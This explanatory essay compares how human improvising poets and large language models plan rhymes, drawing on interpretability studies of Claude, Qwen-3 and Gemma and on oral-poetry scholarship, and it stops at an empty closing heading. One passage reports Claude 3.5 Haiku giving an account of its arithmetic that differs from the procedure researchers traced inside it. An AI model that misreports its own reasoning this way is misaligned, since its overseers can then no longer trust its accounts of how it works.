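# Rhyme planning in human verse and in language models

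## Three ways to arrive at a rhyme

Rhyme planning means deciding how a line of verse will end before writing the words that lead up to the ending. Some poets and live performers describe working this way. Since 2025, researchers have also looked for this kind of planning in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Much of that research goes back to one couplet. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

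The poem is a couplet, a pair of lines whose endings rhyme. A line is a stretch of verse with a definite end, such as the end of a row in print or of a melodic phrase in song. Two endings rhyme when they match in sound from the last stressed vowel onward, as "grab it" and "rabbit" do. The rhyme word is the word at the end of a line that carries the rhyme, here "rabbit".

A rhyme family is the set of all words that rhyme with one another. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, a study of rhyming in 23 models, name each family after its shared ending, so "king" and "ring" belong to the *-ing* family. Teachers of verse use a similar idea. On Mallorca, where poets sing improvised stanzas at each other in front of an audience, beginners start by learning to think in "families" of word endings, according to the folklorist Venla Sykäri in *Beginning from the End* (2017).

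The second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first and also make sense after it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, says that the second line of the carrot poem has to rhyme with "grab it" and explain why the carrot gets grabbed.

### Three orders of work

Under late choice, the writer composes the line for sense alone and doesn't think about the rhyme word until the end. Suppose the first line is about grabbing a carrot and ends in "grab it". Hunger is a reason to grab a carrot, so the writer might begin the second line with "His hunger was like a starving" and only then search for a last word that makes sense and rhymes with "grab it". Anthropic's researchers expected to find this in Claude. They looked for two parallel strands of computation, one favouring a word that makes sense and the other a word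 that rhymes, which would combine at the end of the line.

A writer may instead settle on the sound before having a word for it, which is called sound-first composition. While writing "His hunger was like a", the writer knows that the line has to end in *-abbit* and can keep the last place open for a noun, but thinks of "rabbit" only late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found something close to this in Qwen-3, a family of models that anyone can download and inspect. Given the opening line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the largest Qwen-3 model they traced began its second line with little sign of a planned ending. About halfway through, activity tied to the *-ayed* sound carried over from the first line, and the model finished with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The line rhymes, but "laid" is ungrammatical, since shadows lie or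 lay. One such error doesn't establish how the model composed the line, though it is the kind one would expect when the sound comes first and the word has to fit it.

In rhyme-first composition, the writer chooses the ending before the rest of the line. They run through the rhyme family, pick "rabbit", and then look for a sentence that could end there. The carrot suggests hunger, hunger suggests a comparison, and "like a starving" leads to "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) defines planning in a model the same way, as committing to a candidate ending before writing the line and then composing towards it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which describes the carrot experiment, reported signs of this planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in about half of the poems examined.

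Suppose someone stops each of these writers after the words "His hunger was" and asks how the line will end. The late chooser doesn't know, the sound-first writer knows only that the ending will rhyme with "grab it", and the rhyme-first writer has already chosen "rabbit". If the line must end in "habit" instead, the first two writers have nothing to undo. The rhyme-first writer has to drop the planned comparison to a starving rabbit, because hunger can be "a powerful habit" but "a starving habit" makes little sense.

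Researchers who study language models divide what the rhyme-first writer does into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one. Hanna and Ameisen count carrying a rhyme sound ahead as forward planning, and they conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward in couplets with little sign of planning backward. A claim that a model "plans its rhymes" can therefore describe sound-first or rhyme-first composition, which differ a good deal in how difficult they are for the model.

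All three writers may write the same seven words, and a reader cannot tell from the finished line whether "rabbit" came first or last. At most, a large collection of lines might show a tendency. Maar and colleagues take second lines out of their couplets, cut off the last word and have the model supply a new one without the first line to rhyme with. If the model chose the earlier words to lead to a rhyme, the new word should belong to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

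### The odds against late choice

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the late chooser is up against. Suppose that the sense of a nearly finished line allows 40 different words in the last place. Suppose also that the writer knows 10,000 common words and that 5 of them belong to the family in question. If sense and sound have nothing to do with each other, each of the 40 candidates has a 5 in 10,000 chance of rhyming, and the expected number of words that fit both demands is

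40 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.02.

That is about one success in fifty lines. A family of 50 words raises the expected number of fits only to 0.2 per line. For the family of five to produce one expected fit per line, 2,000 words would have to make sense in the gap, a fifth of the whole vocabulary.

The rhyme-first writer has the same few rhymes to choose from, but the shortage is easier to handle because the line is still empty. The writer needs only a sentence that ends in one of the five words, and a great many sentences do. The sound-first writer also benefits, by avoiding gaps that only a few words could fill.

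The calculation overstates the danger because sense and sound are not independent in an actual poem. A line about a carrot makes "rabbit" a likely word whatever it sounds like, and "like a starving" narrows the choice to living things. A late chooser might well have ended this couplet the same way, which is one reason the couplet alone does not show how Claude wrote it. A model also gives every word some probability instead of working from a list of permitted words, so a strong enough pull towards the rhyme can make a mediocre fit more likely than a better one that does not rhyme.

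Poets can also accept looser rhymes. The Finnish freestyle rappers whom Sykäri interviewed match the vowels of an ending and let the consonants vary, so that *suoraan* rhymes with *vuokraan*. Each such loosening gives the writer more words to choose from. Hanna and Ameisen scored their models on both strict and vowel-only rhymes. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced a strict rhyme in about 60% of couplets and a vowel-only rhyme, such as "craze" with "page", in about 80%. A writer who chooses the rhyme word late can improve the odds in various ways, but still risks a missed rhyme or a twisted sentence.

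A failed gamble on a rhyme matters less when the writer can go back. A poet at a desk can cross the line out, but a rapper in a Finnish freestyle battle has, by Sykäri's account, between 40 seconds and a minute for some 16 to 24 lines, or about two and a half seconds a line, and the audience has already heard the words leading up to the missing rhyme.

### One token at a time

A language model is in the rapper's position. Its developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. It writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token available to it, and one of those tokens is added to the text. The model cannot erase a token once it has been added.

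A language model writes one token at a time, but its computation at one token can include information about a word several tokens ahead. In a series of layers, the model builds up a long list of numbers at every token of the text, and the computation at later tokens can draw on the lists at earlier ones. In a couplet, the obvious place to look for a planned rhyme is the line-break token at the end of the first line, when the model has processed "grab it" but has not written any of the second line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had open models complete couplets of this kind, and the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break.

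A model can also plan by printing a list of rhymes before it starts the poem, much as a poet might jot them in the margin. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when it appears in the model's output and implicit when it exists only in the model's internal activity. The debate about rhyme in models concerns implicit planning.

### What an observer can find out

Four terms recur in research on that internal activity. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers have tied to one idea, such as "rabbit", usually by looking at the text that triggers it. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether the activity contains some piece of information, such as the coming rhyme. Steering means deliberately changing the activity to see how the model's text changes. Activation patching replaces the model's internal state at one place with its state from processing another text.

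The last two, steering and patching, both interfere with the model. Maar and colleagues gave a Google model, Gemma 2 9B, an opening line that ended in "a bird's wing", and it answered with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards the *-ight* family, the answer became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme word itself. Patching is similar. In Ma and Rui's example, a first line ends in "fright" and a natural second line ends in "night". The experimenter runs the model on a line with a different rhyme, copies its internal state from one position, and puts that state into the "fright" run at the same position. If the second line now tends to follow the other rhyme, the copied state helped determine the rhyme.

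A probe can succeed even if the model chooses its rhyme word late. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but nobody would say it plans. Ma and Rui point out that in couplets, the state at the line break may contain traces of the first rhyme word simply because the model attends to that word, even if the rest of the computation never uses them.

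The evidence on human verse is of a different kind, since no one can remove "rabbit" from a poet's mind halfway through a line to see what happens. Manuscripts preserve what a poet wrote down, sometimes in an order that a scholar can reconstruct, but not what the poet decided before writing. Brain scans show where activity rises and falls while someone makes up verse, but they don't come close to identifying the word the person has in mind. Interviews come nearest to the question because they give the poet's own account, but poets can't always explain what they do. Sykäri found during fieldwork that many Cretan composers had trouble explaining how they made their lines, because practice had made so much of the skill automatic.

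Asking a model how it arrived at a rhyme is also no substitute for examining its internal workings. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and then asked how it got the answer. Its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the researchers had traced a different procedure inside the model.

### Two meanings of "improvisation"

The word "improvisation" has a different meaning in the papers on models than in the study of poetry. Jacopin uses "pure improvisation" to mean choosing the rhyme word only when the model must produce it. Lindsey and colleagues use "improvisation" in the same sense for the mechanism they had expected to find. Improvisation here is the opposite of planning, and "late choice" is a less ambiguous name for it.

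Sykäri uses "improvisation" for verse that a performer composes on the spot, within a shared poetic form and with arguments invented for the occasion. The term leaves open when the rhyme is chosen. Cretan composers told her that the usual way to improvise a couplet is to choose both rhyme words first and then build the lines to end on them. EKE's *Basic technique*, a guide to the Basque tradition of sung improvised verse, also has the improviser think of the end of the verse first. Such a performer improvises in Sykäri's sense and plans in Jacopin's. A poet alone at a desk who writes each line up to its last word and only then looks for a rhyme is neither improvising in Sykäri's sense nor planning in Jacopin's.

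Experienced Finnish freestylists told Sykäri that they can plan ahead for a battle, where a punchline needs preparation, and stop doing so when they want a free flow. Observers can also misjudge whether rappers are planning ahead. Sykäri cites an American study of freestyle by Erik Pihel, who thought rappers were looking for rhymes with words they had already said. Yet he also quotes the rapper MC Supernatural, who claimed to be thinking about the next three lines before finishing the first.

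Supernatural's claim can be compared with the rabbit feature in Claude, but the evidence for each has a different weakness. Performers' accounts are mostly self-reports, and no one has tested them by intervening in the middle of a line. The findings on models do come from such interventions, but researchers disagree about whether small open models do what Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do. When a poet and a model both write a line that seems to lead naturally to its rhyme, it is unclear whether they have followed the same strategy or whether the scarcity of rhymes has led two different processes to a similar result.

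## Verse built from ready-made phrases: oral-formulaic composition

The best-known theory of how people compose verse aloud at speed comes from the study of epics, which are long heroic poems. Milman Parry, an American scholar of Greek, wanted to explain why the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* repeat so many phrases. He argued that poets had composed them without writing, and in the 1930s he went to Yugoslavia to record singers who still worked that way, accompanying themselves on the gusle, a bowed instrument with one string. After Parry died in 1935, his assistant Albert Lord continued the work. Lord's book *The Singer of Tales* (1960) became the standard account of oral-formulaic theory.

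In *Studies in the Epic Technique of Oral Verse-Making* (1930), Parry argued that a poet who works only with the spoken word cannot pause over the next word, change a line or read back what came before. He proposed that the singer has a large stock of phrases that already fit the line, built up over many generations, and joins them together as he goes.

### The formula

Parry called such a phrase a formula, which he defined as a group of words "regularly employed under the same metrical conditions" to express one essential idea. Metre is the pattern that governs a line's length and rhythm. Homer uses one phrase, "the goddess bright-eyed Athena", fifty times to fill the same stretch at the end of a line, and in Parry's view its essential idea is "Athena". Parry found 29 expressions in the first 25 lines of the *Iliad* that recur unchanged elsewhere in Homer, and 34 in the first 25 lines of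 the *Odyssey*. More than a quarter of these expressions appear in eight or more other places. By contrast, only one phrase appears as many as seven times in all of Euripides, who wrote his plays down.

The South Slavic epic line has ten syllables and a fixed break after the fourth, which a word hardly ever straddles. The singer therefore needs phrases of four, six and ten syllables. *The Formula*, the third chapter of Lord's book, gives the same ideas at each length. (Marko is a hero of the songs and Prilip is his town.)

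| Idea | First half, 4 syllables | Second half, 6 syllables | Whole line, 10 syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marko said" | *Marko kaže* | *govorio Marko* | *Govorio Kraljeviću Marko* |
| "in Prilip" | *U Prilipu* | *u Prilipu gradu* | *U Prilipu gradu bijelome* |
| "in the tower" | *A na kuli* | *na bijeloj kuli* | *Na bijeloj od kamena kuli* |

The longer versions add padding by calling Prilip "that white city" and describing the tower as white and made of stone. A singer who knows the pattern can also swap the key word, since *u Stambolu* (in Istanbul) and *u Travniku* (in Travnik) fit wherever *u Prilipu* does. Parry called a set of interchangeable phrases like these a system. Lord thought the patterns mattered more than the phrases, because no singer remembers enough phrases to get through a song and each has to make the missing ones by analogy.

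Lord gives an example of a singer fitting a new word, "telegram," into old formulas. Salih Ugljanin, an old singer from Novi Pazar, had a song about a Greek war that he claimed to have made up himself. The older songs had formulas for a letter (*knjiga*, two syllables) and for an official order (*bujruntija*, four). The plural *teligrafe* has four syllables and easily replaced *bujruntija*, but the singular *teligraf* has three. Ugljanin put it into a line that normally announces a letter, *Od sultana brže teljigraf dođe* ("A telegram came swiftly from the sultan"), which gave him eleven syllables, one too many. By the last time the word occurs in the song, he had found a pattern that fit it, *Pa kad takav teligraf dolazi* ("When such a telegram arrived"). He only had to get the syllable count right, because the lines didn't need to rhyme.

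### How much of a passage is formulaic

Lord measured Ugljanin's reliance on formulas in fifteen lines from the "Song of Bagdad", which Ugljanin sang for the phonograph in 1934. In these lines, a woman mounts a white horse and begs it to take her to the city of Kajniđa. Lord avoided the opening of the song, since singers reuse openings, and common scenes such as the writing of a letter. He searched about 12,000 lines from eleven of Ugljanin's songs for repeats and found a quarter of the whole lines and half of the half-lines elsewhere. The rest fitted patterns he found in other lines. For example, the greeting *davur đogo* ("hail, whitey") has no exact match, but Ugljanin greets other horses with *davur doro* and *davur šturan*.

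The count of repeats is the firmer of these two findings. Lord counted the remaining phrases as formulaic if they followed the usual rhythm and syntax and shared at least one word, in the same position, with another line. In 12,000 lines on similar subjects, many phrases would pass this looser test however the singer composed them. Lord based his conclusion that nothing in the poem falls outside the formulaic style on this test and on his expectation that a larger sample would contain more exact repeats.

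### Adding line to line

To build the whole story, the singer relies on stock scenes, which Lord called themes, such as an army arriving at its meeting place. In the book's *Introduction*, he describes how singers expand, shorten and join these scenes, so that each performance is a separate song.

Within a scene the singer adds one line to another, and most lines make sense without the next. Lord checked 2,400 lines for enjambement, the running on of a sentence past the end of a line. He found none in 44.5% of them. In another 40.6% the sentence ran on but could have stopped at the line's end, and 14.9% needed the next line to make sense. Parry called this the "adding style". When Ugljanin describes retainers saddling a horse, he mentions a blanket with sequins, then adds golden tassels, then the four slave girls who wove the blanket, then the four years they spent on it in Dubrovnik. He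 could have stopped after any of these lines. Gainsford's *Homer and Hip-Hop* (2010) gives examples of the same style from rap.

None of this depends on rhyme, and the epic line has no regular end rhyme. Among the fifteen lines that Lord analysed, one neighbouring pair ends alike, in *mogaše* ("could") and *umijaše* ("knew"), because both verbs are in the same tense. The others follow no rhyme scheme. Some lines rhyme internally, such as *Kud god skita, za Aliju pita* ("Wherever he wanders, he asks for Alija"). Rhymed stanzas were rare. John Miles Foley, another scholar of oral epic, reported that one of his informants had improvised a rhyming quatrain in the local epic metre. He told Sykäri in 2006 that the people present had never known the singer to do so before.

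Oral-formulaic theory therefore explains how a singer fits words to a metre, but not how anyone chooses a rhyme, because the singers it describes seldom needed one. They did plan ahead, but only by a line or so. Lord says that a singer feels the need for the next line before he has finished the current one. The singer works forwards, starting with a phrase and filling the six syllables that remain, whereas a poet who chooses the rhyme first starts with the last word and has to find a way to reach it.

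Lord suggests in one place that a later word shaped an earlier one. Ugljanin once sang *konje zasednuše* ("they mounted their horses") where he elsewhere sang *konje zasedoše*. The first half of the next line ended in *krenuše* ("they departed"), and Lord was sure that Ugljanin already had this word in mind and changed the verb to match its sound. He may be right, but the text would look the same if Ugljanin had sung *zasednuše* without *krenuše* in mind and it had then suggested the later word.

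### Rhyme and meaning together

David Rubin, a psychologist at Duke University, studied traditions that do use rhyme. In *Memory in Oral Traditions* (1995), he examines how epics, ballads and children's counting-out rhymes survive for generations without writing. He argues that each word in a song has to suit the story and the beat and, in a ballad, may also have to rhyme. Each requirement alone leaves many possible words, but together they leave few, so a singer can find the right one without having learned the whole text by rote.

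Rubin and Wallace (1989), in *Rhyme and Reason*, measured this effect with single words. People produced a particular target word with a probability of 0.19 when given only a rhyme cue, 0.14 when given only a category cue, and 0.97 when given both. In the carrot couplet, "an animal" might suggest "dog" and "rhymes with *habit*" might suggest "grab it", but both cues together almost certainly lead to "rabbit".

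If the two cues had simply given people two separate chances of hitting on the word, the expected probability would have been

1 − (1 − 0.19) × (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.30.

The actual figure is more than three times as high. Rubin and Wallace concluded that the strengths of two cues do not predict the strength of the pair unless each cue already singles out its target. The pair's strength depends on how many words fit both cues.

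The narrowing that helps a person remember a song can leave a composer stuck. A traditional song must contain a word that fits both sense and rhyme, since somebody has already sung it, but no such word may exist for a half-finished new line. Rubin and Wallace's figure also means that a quick, apt rhyme is poor evidence that the composer chose the word early. Once the sense and sound are fixed, the only suitable word may come to mind at the last moment and still seem inevitable.

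### Homer and freestyle rap

Pihel (1996), in *A Furified Freestyle*, asked whether Parry and Lord's theory also fits freestyle rap. His main example is a 254-line freestyle that the Brooklyn rapper MC Supernatural performed on a New York radio show. Pihel found two obstacles to the comparison. Rap has no consistent metre, because the beat sets the length of a line but the rapper can pack it with syllables or leave gaps. Rap also rhymes, while most oral poetry doesn't. Pihel thinks metre makes composing easier while rhyme mostly makes it harder, which is part of why freestyle audiences admire a good rhyme.

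The ready-made material that Pihel found in rap is largely a stock of rhymes. "MC" often goes with "me", and "freestyle" with "wild". DJ Romeo, a freestylist from Missouri whom Pihel quotes, recommends endings such as "-tion" because they are easy to rhyme. Supernatural also repeats whole phrases, using "I'll tell you what" eleven times, "it don't make a dif'" five times and "far as I can see" three times. According to Pihel, these phrases help with rhyme and rhythm and give the rapper time to think of what to say next. A rapper who needs that time presumably doesn't have the next line ready.

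Pihel is inconsistent about when the rapper chooses the rhyme. In a footnote on the one way rhyme makes freestyling easier, he says that rappers rhyme with a word they have already said. Later, he cites Supernatural's claim, from a 1994 article in the magazine *The Source*, that he thinks three lines ahead, and adds that a rapper must always think a rhyme out ahead of time.

Sykäri objects to the footnote, arguing that Pihel knew too little about rhymed oral poetry to appreciate what Supernatural was telling him about his method. She says it resembles what improvisers in Crete, Mallorca and Finland told her about theirs. Her criticism is fair, though she doesn't mention Pihel's later remark, which agrees with her. The footnote is also partly true, because the second rhyme in a couplet has to match a word the audience has already heard, whichever word the rapper thought of first. The disagreement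 is about whether the rapper already knew the second word when he said the first.

Pihel's examples don't settle this. In one, Supernatural's friend George was eating a bagel in the studio during a radio show. One line of the rap calls George "able", and the next says that he can't perform because he has "a stupid bagel". Pihel thinks that Supernatural arrived at "bagel" while concentrating on a rhyme for "able". But the bagel was in the room, so Supernatural could also have thought of the joke first and chosen "able" to set up the rhyme.

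The evidence is clearer from a later moment, when the record skipped. Supernatural stopped and remarked on it in his ordinary speaking voice, then went straight back to rapping with "He's trippin' out, I'll still rip", which echoes the sound of "skipped". He cannot have planned that rhyme three lines earlier, because the record had not yet skipped. So he fits some of his rhymes to a word he has already said. He may still usually think three lines ahead, but the only evidence for that is his own statement.

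### Formulas and a model's learned phrases

A language model can be compared to a singer of this kind, with learned phrases in place of formulas. Lord says that singers pick up formulas as children pick up speech, by hearing and using them, and that it may be impossible to tell a phrase a singer remembers from one he has made by analogy. *Formularity* (Bozzone, 2024) uses research on language acquisition and everyday usage to reinterpret Homer's formulas. A model likewise learns common phrases from large amounts of text, along with patterns that accept many different words.

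The similarity between singers and language models helps to explain why both are fluent. Ugljanin can sing for hours because he rarely has to build a half-line from nothing, and a model can produce a well-formed phrase at every step because it has learned which words usually go together. Even for fluency, the similarity is limited, because the singer's phrases are the right length for his metre, while a model learns most of its phrases from text that isn't verse.

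Language models and oral poets both use stock phrases, but this likeness does not explain when the rhyme is chosen. A writer could produce "golden light" by writing "golden" and then choosing the familiar next word, or by choosing "light" first and using "golden" to lead up to it. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards the *-ight* family, its line ended in "bathed in a golden light", so the change of rhyme family affected which familiar phrase the model used. Only the intervention could reveal that effect. Counting repeated phrases in a model's poems, as Lord did with Ugljanin's songs, would measure how much the model relies on stock language but not the order in which it makes its choices.

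A poet can also use a formula and choose the rhyme first. Sykäri quotes two couplets from Crete, one mocking a village's voters and the other a café's customers. Their second lines share a ready-made frame. By her account, the poet wanted to end on "voters" and chose the rhyme word of the previous line to match. That line is about a boat full of oranges.

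## Live poets who compose from the last rhyme backwards

The couplet about the café's customers works the same way. It is a *mandinadha*, the traditional rhyming couplet of Crete, with two lines of fifteen syllables each. In the first line, tomatoes sprout on top of the dung, and the line ends on *domátes* (tomatoes). In the second, the poet calls the customers "the same shit" as the café's owner, and the line ends on *pelátes* (customers). According to Sykäri, the poet started from the customers, although the audience hears about the tomatoes first.

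In her reconstruction, the poet begins with the insult. The ready-made frame supplies nearly all of the second line, leaving only the last word, which names whoever is as bad as the owner. *Pelátes* completes the argument. The first line can then be about almost anything, provided that its last word rhymes with *pelátes*. The metre requires a stress on the second-to-last syllable, and the poet can't shift a word's stress to force a rhyme because stress distinguishes words in Greek. *Domátes* fits, so the poet needs a sentence that ends in tomatoes. Cretan poets often open with an image from nature, and the dung loosely parallels the café. In performance, the poet says the first line first, although it was composed second.

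The poet therefore fits the earlier line to the later rhyme word. The couplet about the village's voters uses the same frame with a different victim at the end, and its opening is different too.

Sykäri inferred this order from the words. The composer Georgos Sifakis recited both couplets to her as examples of the outspoken style of eastern Crete, not to explain how he had made them. Her inference is still a good one, because neither opening has much to do with the insult that follows. A poet who made the first line for its sense and then looked for a rhyme would have had little reason to mention tomatoes.

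She calls the first line of such a couplet the priming line and the second the argument line. The priming line is lighter and sets up the rhyme, while the argument line makes the point. "Priming" is her translation of *pohjustus*, which the Finnish rapper MC Kajo used when he explained his method to her.

### Three ways to make a couplet

Sykäri began asking Cretan composers about their technique during fieldwork in 1997. Her 2017 study compares their answers with those of improvisers in Mallorca and Finland. In Mallorca, she interviewed Mateu Matas, known as Xurí, and Maribel Servera in 2015. Both perform and teach improvised verse. The Finnish improvisers were freestyle rappers, including Kajo, who won the national championship in 2009, 2011 and 2015. Sykäri looked at how long a turn lasts in each tradition, how the rhymes are arranged and where the performer puts the strongest line, and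 then compared the performers' explanations with transcripts of their verse.

She found three ways of making a couplet. In one, the poet formulates the whole second line, then adds the first line while performing. Cretan composers told her that an argument line often comes to them ready-made, and they then find another line to go with it.

In another method, the poet picks both rhyme words and then builds the two lines to end on them. Sifakis gave Sykäri an example from his tavern, where he wanted a group of singers to go home. In his couplet he praises the beautiful night, then asks who will be capable of waking up at eight the next morning. The rhyme words are *dayiandísi* (to be capable of) and *ksipnísi* (to wake up). Sykäri thinks that *ksipnísi* most probably came first, because it carries the hint that it is time to leave. The other was easy to find, since many Greek verb forms share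 that ending. The priming line contributes to the meaning of this couplet, as its sentence continues into the argument line.

A poet who has to answer very quickly may start with only the first rhyme word in mind. While singing the first line, the poet chooses a second rhyme word and then makes a line that ends on it. The poet may start without knowing the couplet's point and discover it through the rhyme. Sykäri says the result is sometimes incoherent but often brings out messages the poet hadn't consciously intended.

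Even in this last method, the poet has the second rhyme word before starting the second line, though it can't influence the first line, which the poet is already singing. The carrot couplet is similar, because the first line was already there and the open question was whether Claude had come up with "rabbit" before it wrote "His hunger". In all three methods, the poet has the rhyme word before composing the second line, but the methods differ in how much of the couplet that word can shape.

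Sykäri is less clear about how often poets use each method. She writes that competent improvisers mostly make the second line first or pick both rhyme words, and then calls the method that starts from the first rhyme word alone "equally common". Both can't be true of the same poets, and the groups she interviewed did differ. The Cretans told her that choosing both words first was usual and most effective, whereas some of the Finnish rappers described starting from the first rhyme. Speed probably explains part of the difference. In a Cretan singing session, the company repeats the first line before the singer goes on to the second, which gives the singer time to think. A rapper gets no such break and must produce another couplet immediately afterwards.

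### Ten lines towards a hat

The Mallorcan *glosa* requires the poet to plan further ahead. Two poets, called *glosadors*, take turns singing unaccompanied. They tease each other and take opposite sides, but no jury scores them. A turn today has eight to about twelve lines of seven syllables, with two rhyme families in flexible patterns such as *abba* or *abab*.

Matas and Servera described their basic method to Sykäri. While listening to the opponent's closing lines, the poet invents a "principal idea" for the last two lines of the coming turn, or finishes one already half made. The wording is still approximate, but the two rhyme words are fixed, which also fixes both rhyme families. The poet then sings an opening line, by custom twice, and develops the theme in the same two rhymes before delivering the ending.

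In a performance of 23 January 2015, Matas faced Blai Salom, who had just become a father and was singing in his hat and coat. Matas ended a ten-line turn by asking whether Salom had been wearing the hat when he conceived the child. The last two lines end on *al·lot* (child) and *posat* (on, of the hat). The eight lines before them all end in *-ot* or *-at*. The first ends on *alcavot*, a rude form of address translated into English as "dude". If Matas worked as he described, he chose *alcavot* to rhyme with *al·lot* eight lines later.

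Salom replied that he had taken the hat off, punning that a "bird" had been wearing it. Matas then ended his next turn by saying that Salom had barely hung up the hat before she was pregnant. Matas can't have prepared this ending before Salom's turn, because it depends on Salom's answer, which comes in the second half of an eight-line stanza. Either he drafted it within a few seconds or he was still working on it while he sang his own opening. We can therefore use the transcript to limit how long he can have had the finished idea, which we couldn't do from a performer's recollection alone.

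Matas estimated that he forgets his planned ending perhaps once in every 30 turns and then has to make up a new one as he sings. More often he drops it on purpose because he thinks of a better idea while singing. By then the audience has heard both rhymes, so the new ending has to fit the rhyme families he chose for the old one. His figure is a rough recollection, and he is a very experienced performer, so a beginner would presumably forget more often.

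Matas and Servera seem to know less about the middle of a turn than about the end. They told Sykäri that once they have the principal idea, they take little notice of the order of the other rhymes. Yet in the three turns she transcribed, they mostly use regular groups of four lines.

### MC Kajo, one couplet ahead

Finnish freestyle has no fixed stanza, and a battle turn is a chain of couplets. Kajo, who started at ten, told Sykäri that he now focuses only on the argument lines. While he performs one argument, he invents the next. He then performs a priming line that rhymes with the new argument, making it up as he goes. He says the rhymes and priming lines come without conscious effort.

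The opening of Kajo's first turn in the 2015 final fits this description. His opponent, MC Rivo, had claimed that Kajo was too poor to pay his rent. Kajo answered with the rhyme *suoraan* and *vuokraan*. In the argument line he says that his money will indeed go on rent (*vuokraan*), implying that he is about to win the prize. In the priming line he says only that he will say this straight (*suoraan*). That line could introduce nearly any claim, so it is convenient to produce in a hurry. Sykäri notes that Kajo's priming lines are mostly shorter and more general than his argument lines. He told her that he likes to pause briefly after an argument so that the audience can react.

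Kajo can also plan over longer stretches. He confirmed that it is fairly easy to shape several retorts while the opponent is rapping, put them in order and remember them. In the 2015 turn, six lines tell a story about Rivo chatting backstage and end with Rivo's supposed admission that Kajo would win. The passage has 95 syllables, against 56 in a whole eight-line *glosa*, and Sykäri thinks Kajo had its ending before he began it. But none of the rappers reported choosing the last statement of a whole turn in advance, as the *glosadors* do. Kajo's turn had 36 lines, delivered at about twice the speed of Mallorcan singing.

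### The Basque method

The most detailed account of composing backwards comes from the Basque Country, where improvised sung verse fills arenas. The 2005 national final sold 13,025 tickets, John Miles Foley reports in the Basque special issue of the journal *Oral Tradition* (2007). The master of ceremonies gives the improvisers, called *bertsolaris*, a topic, such as when two of the finalists had to play the parents of three small children with a rare weekend to themselves. The improvisers usually have less than a minute before they must sing a verse, or *bertso*, in a prescribed form.

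Andoni Egaña, who won that final and the three before it, explains how they do this in *The process of creating improvised Bertsos* (2007), an article in the same issue. Much of his account also appears in an earlier book by Garzia, Sarasua and Egaña, *The art of bertsolaritza* (2001), which also covers the history and theory of the art. His basic rule is to think up the end first. A singer who knows where the verse will finish has a clearer path to follow, and the audience, hearing the verse from the beginning, gets the strongest line last and as a surprise. Egaña thinks it is better to start weakly and finish well than the reverse.

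A *bertso* normally keeps to a single rhyme family, with four or five rhyme words in the common forms and as many as nine in the rarer ones. Repeating a rhyme word in the same sense is a fault called *poto*, which juries penalise more than any other technical error. So the poet needs a last word that ends the verse well and rhymes with enough other words that suit the topic.

Egaña compares a well-ordered memory for rhymes to a daisy. He lists 20 words ending in *-ina* and puts the most versatile, such as *egina* (done) and *ezina* (impossibility), in the centre. Nouns such as *sorgina* (witch) and *erregina* (queen) share one petal, and adjectives and loanwords each have their own. A singer who moves from petal to petal is less likely to repeat a word and also has to vary the sentences, because a line that ends in an adjective is built differently from one that ends in a noun. Egaña presents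 this as one possible arrangement, and every singer has a personal one, conscious or not.

He applies all this to a verse that Aitor Mendiluze improvised at a festival in Elgoibar in 1997. The topic was a good friend who offers you pills to improve your performance. According to Egaña, Mendiluze first thought that he would be better but no longer himself, and he fitted this into a line of ten syllables and a line of eight. Egaña gives two other wordings that would have fitted the metre, one ending on *utzita* and one on *gabe*. Mendiluze preferred a version ending on *ordea* (though), partly for its impact and partly because he knew that *-ea* would give him enough rhymes for the rest of the verse. By then 15 or 20 seconds had passed. The table gives the seven rhyme words in the order the audience heard them.

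| Rhyme word | What Mendiluze sings | When the word came to him |
|---|---|---|
| *noblea* (honest) | He thought his friend faithful and honest | While singing |
| *gordea* (hidden) | The friend has a dark side that he kept hidden | While singing |
| *dotorea* (nice) | The offer is not as nice as it seems | While singing |
| *umorea* (mood) | The pills will improve his mood | While singing |
| *doblea* (double) | They will double his skills | While singing |
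| *hobea* (better) | After taking them he may be better than he is | Half a second before starting |
| *ordea* (though) | He will be better, but he will not be himself | During the pause, with the main idea |

Mendiluze knew what he wanted to say before he chose a rhyme word, and he chose among several ways of saying it by considering the rhymes each would commit him to. Those rhymes then influenced what he said. He had no particular wish to call the offer "not nice", but *dotorea* was available and expressed the judgement he needed. Egaña concedes that no *bertsolari* says exactly what he or she wants to say, only what the metre and the stored rhymes permit.

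Egaña tells the story in the third person and doesn't quote Mendiluze, so the "half a second" is his reconstruction of a colleague's thoughts, not a measurement. His account of failures is more persuasive, since a champion has little to gain by describing them. Sometimes the singer can't think of an ending but has to start anyway because the audience is growing impatient. Egaña says this has happened to every improviser more than once, and that it is very hard to finish well from there. At other times the singer forgets the ending halfway through and has to invent another, which is seldom as good.

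Planning too much is also risky. A nervous beginner may prepare every word in advance and then recite from memory, so that one slip can ruin the whole verse. Egaña repeats the usual advice to make up the verse while singing it. Mendiluze had two of his seven rhyme words ready when he began singing.

### Preparing an ending while the rival sings

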